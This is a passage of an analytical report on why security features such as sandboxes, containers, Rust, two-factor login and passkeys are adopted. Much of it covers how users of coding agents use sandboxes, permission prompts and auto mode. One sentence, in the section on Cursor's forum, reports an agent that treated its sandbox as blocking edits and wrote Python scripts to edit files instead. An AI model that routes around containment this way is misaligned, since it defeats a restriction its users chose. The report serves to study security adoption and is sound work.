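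The figures for indirect use overstate the protection. Alhindi and Hallett give the example of a terminal program that counts because a chain of dependencies leads to an SSH client with a sandbox, though the rest of the program may have no protection. The figures for direct use partly understate the protection, since some packages contain only documentation and have nothing to sandbox. Counting packages also gives some programs more weight than others, since 97 of the 406 Debian packages that use a sandbox are versions of the Firefox browser.

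To sandbox a program, developers have to know every file and system call it needs, which is difficult for a large program. If they forget one, the system may kill the program without a clear explanation, leaving them to work out which rule it broke. They may also have to reorganise the program. The developer of gmid, a small server that delivers files and runs scripts, had to split it into two processes because, on Linux and FreeBSD, a script would have inherited the server's restrictions and might not have worked. The split let the developer confine the process that receives requests without confining the one that runs scripts.

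The amount of code varies widely too. Gmid's sandbox takes 549 lines with Linux's seccomp, 96 with OpenBSD's Pledge and Unveil, and 28 with FreeBSD's Capsicum. The difficulty of the code probably discourages some developers, but it can't explain all of the differences in rates of use. OpenBSD's tools have the highest rate, but FreeBSD has the lowest, even though its sandbox took the least code in gmid. Many developers who use seccomp also choose to write detailed rules that are harder than the basic ones.

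OpenBSD shows that a pure-safety feature can become nearly universal where one team is willing to do the work itself. Its sandboxing tools are equally easy to use in every program, yet 92% of the processes running after start-up had a sandbox, compared with 1.5% of packages. OpenBSD's maintainers put security first and sandboxed the programs that come with the system. Most packages come from outside developers, who may have written them for several systems and have little to gain from adding a sandbox for one of them. The two groups of programs aren't fully comparable, because system services often need protection more than ordinary packages do.

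Alhindi and Hallett suggest making restrictions the default. They point to Deno, a tool for running JavaScript programs, which gives a program no access to files or the network until the developer asks for it.

The sandboxes in coding agents avoid much of the burden that Alhindi and Hallett describe. Claude Code and Codex restrict programs from the outside, so the developer of a test runner doesn't have to write any sandbox code. One company can sandbox thousands of programs this way, though some of them will break.

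### Containers

Containers also restrict programs from the outside, but their appeal came much more from convenience. Docker, which made containers popular after its release in 2013, lets a developer package a program with its libraries and settings and run it in much the same way on a laptop, a test server or a cloud machine.

Security was often a reason for caution about containers. Companies that moved from virtual machines to containers gave up a separate kernel for each program, accepting weaker isolation for faster starts and easier deployment. But a program that had run directly on a shared server would usually have been better isolated in a container.

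Docker also spread seccomp to people who might never have used it otherwise. Since 2016, it has by default applied a seccomp filter to each container that blocks dozens of rarely needed system calls. A developer who starts a container to get the right version of a database also gets a basic sandbox without writing any seccomp code. Alhindi and Hallett's count includes some of the software that runs containers but not all the programs people run inside them, so it misses one of the main ways seccomp reaches users.

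This kind of bundling can also spread a weak version of the safety feature. Developers who use containers for convenience have no particular reason to keep restrictions that get in their way. Docker's "privileged" option removes most of these restrictions and often makes a puzzling error disappear, and the container remains just as useful for deployment. Likewise, a team that uses containers to give each coding agent a clean start may still hand the agent the team's production passwords.

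### Rust in Android

Programs written in C and C++ manage their own memory, and a small mistake can let them read or overwrite data that belongs to something else. Attackers often exploit these mistakes to take control of a program. The Rust language gives developers similar control, but its compiler checks for most of these mistakes before the program runs and rejects code that breaks its rules. Developers can relax some of the rules, but only in sections they mark as "unsafe".

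Google began using Rust in its Android operating system for security and later found that it also saved time. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that memory mistakes accounted for less than 20% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2025 for the first time, compared with an industry norm of about 70%. Google had found one potential memory vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, and fixed it before release. Android's older C and C++ code had about 1,000 memory vulnerabilities per million lines.

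Vander Stoep describes this as a more than 1,000-fold reduction. One vulnerability in 5 million lines is a 5,000-fold reduction, but an estimate based on a single vulnerability is unreliable. If Google was lucky and should have expected five or six, the reduction would still be about 900-fold. Researchers have also had longer to search the old code for mistakes, so the gap may narrow as the Rust code ages, but it is very unlikely to disappear.

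The time savings are smaller but easier to notice at work. Compared with C++ changes of similar size, Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions and spent about 25% less time in review. Google rolled back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. Rolling back a change can delay other teams and lead to a formal investigation, so Vander Stoep considers the lower rollback rate the most important gain.

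These comparisons don't prove that Rust caused all of the improvement. Many of the same engineers write both languages, so differences in skill are a less likely explanation, but these engineers may use the two languages for different jobs. Changing an old C++ component that hundreds of others rely on is riskier than adding a new component in Rust, even if both changes are the same number of lines. The figures also cover only the period after a change reaches review, so they leave out the time engineers spend learning Rust and writing the code, as well as the cost of training and tools.

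Google used very little Rust until 2022. Its use grew quickly in 2023, and by 2025 the company was adding slightly more new Rust than C++ to Android. Vander Stoep calls the effect on delivery "the biggest surprise". The measured productivity gain therefore can't have been the original reason for the switch, although engineers had said in a 2022 survey that Rust was easier to review. Google was willing to invest in safety first, partly because it bears much of the cost of fixing Android's vulnerabilities.

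Productivity gains may also appear too slowly to attract new users. Review times shifted strongly in Rust's favour between 2023 and 2024, which Vander Stoep suspects was because the team had become more experienced. A small company that tried Rust for six months could easily see only the time spent learning it. Google's results may now persuade other companies to start, but they would be adopting Rust for a gain that someone else had already done the work to discover.

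### Testing convenience by itself

People are sometimes willing to give up time for security alone. In *Dancing Pigs or Externalities?*, Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson (2018) gave participants a simulated bank account containing real money. Two-factor login made each login take longer, and participants decided whether to use it after learning how likely a break-in was and how much it would reduce that risk. More than half made the choice that was best for them financially, and they were more likely to do so when the risk was high.

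Unlike most people deciding whether to use a security measure, participants in the experiment knew the odds and could lose money within days. A Twitter user in 2020 didn't know the chance of losing their account or how much two-factor login would lower it. People may therefore choose convenience partly because they are unsure how valuable security is. But general warnings don't provide this information. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who had heard of incidents involving AI agents were no more careful about approving actions.

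Rewards are a cleaner test of bundling than passkeys. They leave the security feature unchanged, so any increase in uptake should come from the reward. Some online games, for example, give players a small bonus, such as a decoration for their character, if they turn on two-factor login. *Get a Free Item Pack with Every Activation!* cites a 2015 survey by Cristofaro and colleagues in which 35% to 53% of respondents used two-factor login voluntarily and only 9% to 19% because of an incentive. Few services offered an incentive at the time, so the low figure doesn't show that incentives fail. If players can keep the decoration after turning two-factor login off, they have as little reason to leave it on as IPv6 users had to turn on IPsec.

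Defaults can raise uptake without making a feature more attractive. Some websites now create a passkey automatically after a user logs in with a saved password. *World Passkey Day* (2026), a benchmark for companies that are introducing passkeys, reports an increase of up to 62% from this change. If that means 62% more passkeys, a website where 22% of users had created one could reach about 36%, the average in the *Passkey Index*, through this change alone. That is the best case, and most websites would presumably see a smaller increase. But somebody could easily mistake the effect of a default for the effect of convenience.

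Convenience may also make companies more willing to turn a feature on by default, since a feature that saves time carries much less risk of complaints and lost customers than a tedious one. Yahoo Japan would probably find it harder to require a login method that took 20 seconds longer than a password. Convenience could therefore matter most to the people who set the defaults, even if it persuades only a minority of users to change a setting themselves.

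## Whether users of coding agents turn containment on

The makers of coding agents disagree about whether containment should be on by default. Codex, Cursor and Zed restrict the agent's commands from the first session. Claude Code has a sandbox too, but it stays off until the user turns it on.

### What new users get

Claude Code launched with permission prompts as its main protection. In 2025 Anthropic added an optional sandbox, which users turn on by typing "/sandbox". OpenAI's Codex instead applies its sandbox automatically in the default permissions mode. When Cursor introduced its sandbox, users could choose "Ask Every Time" if they didn't want commands to run automatically inside it.

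In 2026 Anthropic also changed Claude Code's default, but to auto mode rather than the sandbox. The change first covered most subscription plans. Anthropic says that in newer versions, all interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code start in auto mode. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* treats the sandbox as a separate setting and lists the isolation needed for hands-off work in auto mode as "None; a sandbox or container adds defense in depth". A new user can therefore get far fewer permission prompts without any containment.

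Even a sandbox that is on by default may not cover the agent someone uses. The Zed editor restricts the terminal and web-fetching tools of its own agent, but not agents from other makers that users connect to it. On Windows, its sandbox works only through WSL, a Linux system that runs inside Windows.

### How many people contain their agents

The most direct evidence is a small survey by Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*. Of 68 people who used coding agents, 26 (38%) ran them in an isolated environment, 7 (10%) had stopped doing so, and 35 (51%) never had. Those who still isolated their agents mostly used separate products, such as Docker Sandboxes or a full virtual machine.

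The 38% may leave out some people whose agents were contained. Seven of the 35 who had never used an isolated environment said their agent's built-in sandbox was enough, and counting them raises the share to 49%. Some Codex users may also have been in its default sandbox without thinking of it as an isolated environment. But 87% of the respondents used Claude Code, so some who relied on a built-in sandbox may never have turned it on.

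The share among developers in general could easily be lower. A third of the respondents worked in cybersecurity. Prasakis, who was building a sandbox, recruited the respondents through a professional network, a start-up community and a university course, and describes the results as anecdotal.

In the larger survey by Wu and colleagues, 53% of developers said they restricted their agents' access, a broader category that could include anything from a rule that hides one folder to a separate virtual machine. Only 20% said they logged or audited what their agents did.

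Anthropic has data on many more people, but it has published figures for permissions rather than for sandbox use. By August 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had bypassed permission prompts at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. In June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Some of these rules allowed every shell command, and many more allowed any Python or Node program, which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent.

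These figures don't show how many agents ran without containment. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts bypassed, but Anthropic recommends that mode only inside isolated containers and virtual machines, so some of those sessions may have been contained.

Public configuration files provide evidence independent of the vendors, though with the same limitation. UpGuard (2026), a security company, collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files from public GitHub projects. It found that 22.2% let the agent delete files without asking and 19.7% let it push code to a remote repository. Only 1.1% contained any rule that forbade an action.

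UpGuard's *1 in 5 Developers Grant AI Vibe Coding Tools Unrestricted Workstation Access* (2026), the press release about this research, claims more than the data supports. One developer may have several settings files, and permission to delete files is not unrestricted access. People normally keep these files out of shared projects, so those who published theirs may be unusual. Above all, someone who lets an agent delete files without asking may have confined that agent to a single folder with a sandbox.

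*Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) found broad permissions to run commands in only 67 of 2,660 public agent set-ups, or 2.5%. Many of the set-ups had no settings that could grant such permissions. Among the 533 that had settings files or scripts that run automatically, the share was 12.6%. Both figures are lower than UpGuard's, probably partly because people prepare many of these set-ups for others to use, while UpGuard examined developers' personal settings.

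Kapner and colleagues also corrected a mistake in how their software judged permissions for "find". It had marked them as dangerous because "find" can start other programs, but Claude Code doesn't automatically approve that use. UpGuard had called the same permission a risk for the same reason, and the permission appeared in 29% of UpGuard's files.

People seem to restrict agents much less often than they restrict other automated tools. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) found declared permission limits in 31 of 6,145 agent configuration files, about 0.5%, compared with 33% of the files that control GitHub's automated workflows. The software that searched for the limits was unreliable, so the true share for agents could be higher. Developers may also set limits on their own machines, where a search of public projects can't find them.

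### Protection or fewer interruptions

Vendors usually present containment as a way to improve productivity as well as security. Anthropic lists security, fewer prompts and more independent work among the main reasons to use its sandbox. OpenAI cites approval fatigue first when explaining why Codex's sandbox matters. Cursor emphasized productivity the most. When it introduced its sandbox, it promised fewer interruptions while keeping "the existing level of security".

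Docker (2026) sells its sandboxes with the slogan "Run Agents in YOLO Mode, Safely". In YOLO mode, an agent works without asking permission, and Docker argues that agents only improve productivity when people let them do this. Zed mentions that approving every action is tedious, but writes more about attacks and the damage an agent could do.

None of the surveys or file counts recorded how vendors presented the sandbox to each user, so they can't show which message persuades more people. A vendor could test this by telling half its new users that the sandbox reduces prompts and the other half that it protects their files, then comparing how many in each group still have it on a month later.

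Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more autonomy, and more than half of the responses were requests for clear limits, visible actions or a way to undo mistakes.

Many developers seem to give agents more freedom without first adding the safeguards they say they want. In a survey of 203 people, Wu and colleagues compared the autonomy that developers gave agents in 11 activities with their use of various safeguards. None of the 110 comparisons showed a significant relationship, though a survey of this size could miss a weak one.

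### Why people leave it off or give up on it

Many people never get as far as weighing the costs. Prasakis asked the 35 people who had never used an isolated environment for their reasons, and they could choose more than one:

| Reason | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Had never considered it | 21 | 60% |
| Didn't know of any good options | 11 | 31% |
| Security benefit didn't seem worth the effort | 9 | 26% |
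| Built-in sandbox was enough | 7 | 20% |
| Seemed too difficult | 4 | 11% |

Turning containment on by default could reach the people who had never considered it, as automatic enrolment did with two-factor login. It would do less for people who have tried containment and given up. Six of the seven former users said the security benefit wasn't worth the effort. The group is tiny, but their answers suggest that security alone may not persuade people to put up with the inconvenience.

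The inconvenience usually comes from ordinary development work. Among the 33 current and former users, eight had trouble with network connections, eight had to recreate their tools, logins and settings inside the sandbox, and seven found it hard or slow to share files with it. Nine of the 26 current users, however, reported no significant difficulties. Several respondents wanted a sandbox they would barely notice, or a saved set-up they could reuse.

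In *Allow list disappears unless you choose sandbox*, a thread on Cursor's forum, JenC wanted to bypass the sandbox "because so many things fail there which wastes time", but found one alternative too annoying and another unsafe. The agent often treated the sandbox as blocking normal edits and wrote Python scripts to edit files instead.

Some failures come from the sandbox software itself. In threads on the Cursor forum from April and May 2026, users reported that the sandbox could not start with the Mac's standard command shell, could not look up internet addresses, or worked in a development container only after they turned off some of the container's security options. Most of the threads had fewer than 100 views, so they are better evidence of what kinds of problems occur than of how often they occur.

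Codex has had similar problems. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* includes a report that setup of Codex's Windows sandbox failed across six versions and blocked all file reads and writes. In another report, Codex crashed on Linux kernels without Landlock, and users had to turn sandboxing off completely to keep working. Users may leave sandboxing off long after such a bug is fixed, because they may have little reason to change a setting that works.

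Sandboxing has been especially difficult on Windows. OpenAI built its own sandbox for Codex because Windows didn't provide a suitable one. Claude Code's sandbox runs on Windows only through WSL, while its auto mode works with or without WSL. About a third of the people in Prasakis's survey used Windows, though some of them also used other systems.

Distrust can also keep people from using a built-in sandbox. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026), a study of practitioners' writings, found no shared view of how a sandbox should work. One writer recommends running agents in a secure sandbox but hasn't seen "convincing enough documentation" of the built-in ones to trust them. The writer thinks a Docker or Apple container is a reasonable choice for most people.

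### Two problems with Cowork's virtual machine

Claude Cowork's users don't have to turn containment on. They are mostly office workers, whom Anthropic doesn't expect to judge whether a shell command is safe. Cowork therefore runs commands in a virtual machine that can reach only the folders the user has shared.

In the first version, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, including the control loop that sends requests to the model and carries out its decisions. This design was strong because no program outside the machine could grant the agent an exception. But if the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork didn't work at all, and Claude couldn't help the user find the cause.

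Anthropic moved the control loop outside the virtual machine and kept code execution inside it. Claude can now respond when the virtual machine fails, and any code it runs still faces the same limits on files and network access. Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal. But the virtual machine no longer contains the loop, so security depends more on Anthropic's own software. Anthropic has found that the isolation software it builds itself tends to be weaker than established tools.

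It also moved local connectors, add-ons that link Claude to other software on the computer, out of the virtual machine. They had been hard to audit and tended to break when the virtual machine updated, and some needed to reach a database or another program on the user's computer. Administrators can decide which of these connectors employees may use.

The second problem was that companies could not see what the agent was doing. Many install endpoint detection and response software, which monitors employees' computers for signs of an attack. Cowork's virtual machine isolated Claude from the rest of the computer, but this also prevented the security software from inspecting activity inside the virtual machine, which it could detect only as a single program.

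Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve logs of Cowork's activity, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring. A log may help a company investigate a leak afterward without helping to stop it. Strong containment could therefore make Cowork harder to approve at companies whose security rules require monitoring every computer, even though these companies may care most about containing it.

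### Who decides

A developer who turns off a sandbox gets all of the time saved but often bears only part of the risk. If the agent then leaks a customer database, most of the loss falls on the employer and its customers.

Working on something important doesn't reliably make developers more careful. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 developers worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. They approved agent actions without close review more often than other developers did for six of the seven types of action. But 31% of the practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions said they were more careful at work than on personal projects.

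Employers can decide for their developers whether to use containment. Claude Code's central settings let a company turn the sandbox on for everyone, block commands if the sandbox can't start, and prevent the agent from requesting exceptions. The existence of these settings isn't evidence of how many companies require the sandbox. Stripe has in effect required isolation for its minions, since an engineer who starts one from Slack doesn't have to decide whether to isolate it.

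Other employers have chosen to reduce prompts without requiring containment. Gusto adopted auto mode because its engineers were so tired of prompts that they were starting to bypass permission checks. Garner Health replaced its handwritten lists of allowed commands with auto mode. Anthropic chose both companies as examples to promote auto mode, so they may not be typical. Anthropic also makes auto mode the default for its own staff.

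Insurers and business customers could use contracts to require containment, much as Visa and Mastercard required merchants to use HTTPS. This would give a company a financial reason to prevent losses that would otherwise fall on its customers. The contract would need to require more than buying a tool with a sandbox, because developers could still leave the sandbox off or let the agent bypass it.

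A strict requirement also makes sandbox failures more disruptive. If an employer doesn't let Claude Code work without its sandbox and the sandbox can't start, the agent can't run commands until somebody fixes the problem. The employer therefore needs people who can fix it quickly. Otherwise, a bug that one developer would have worked around in a minute could delay a whole team.
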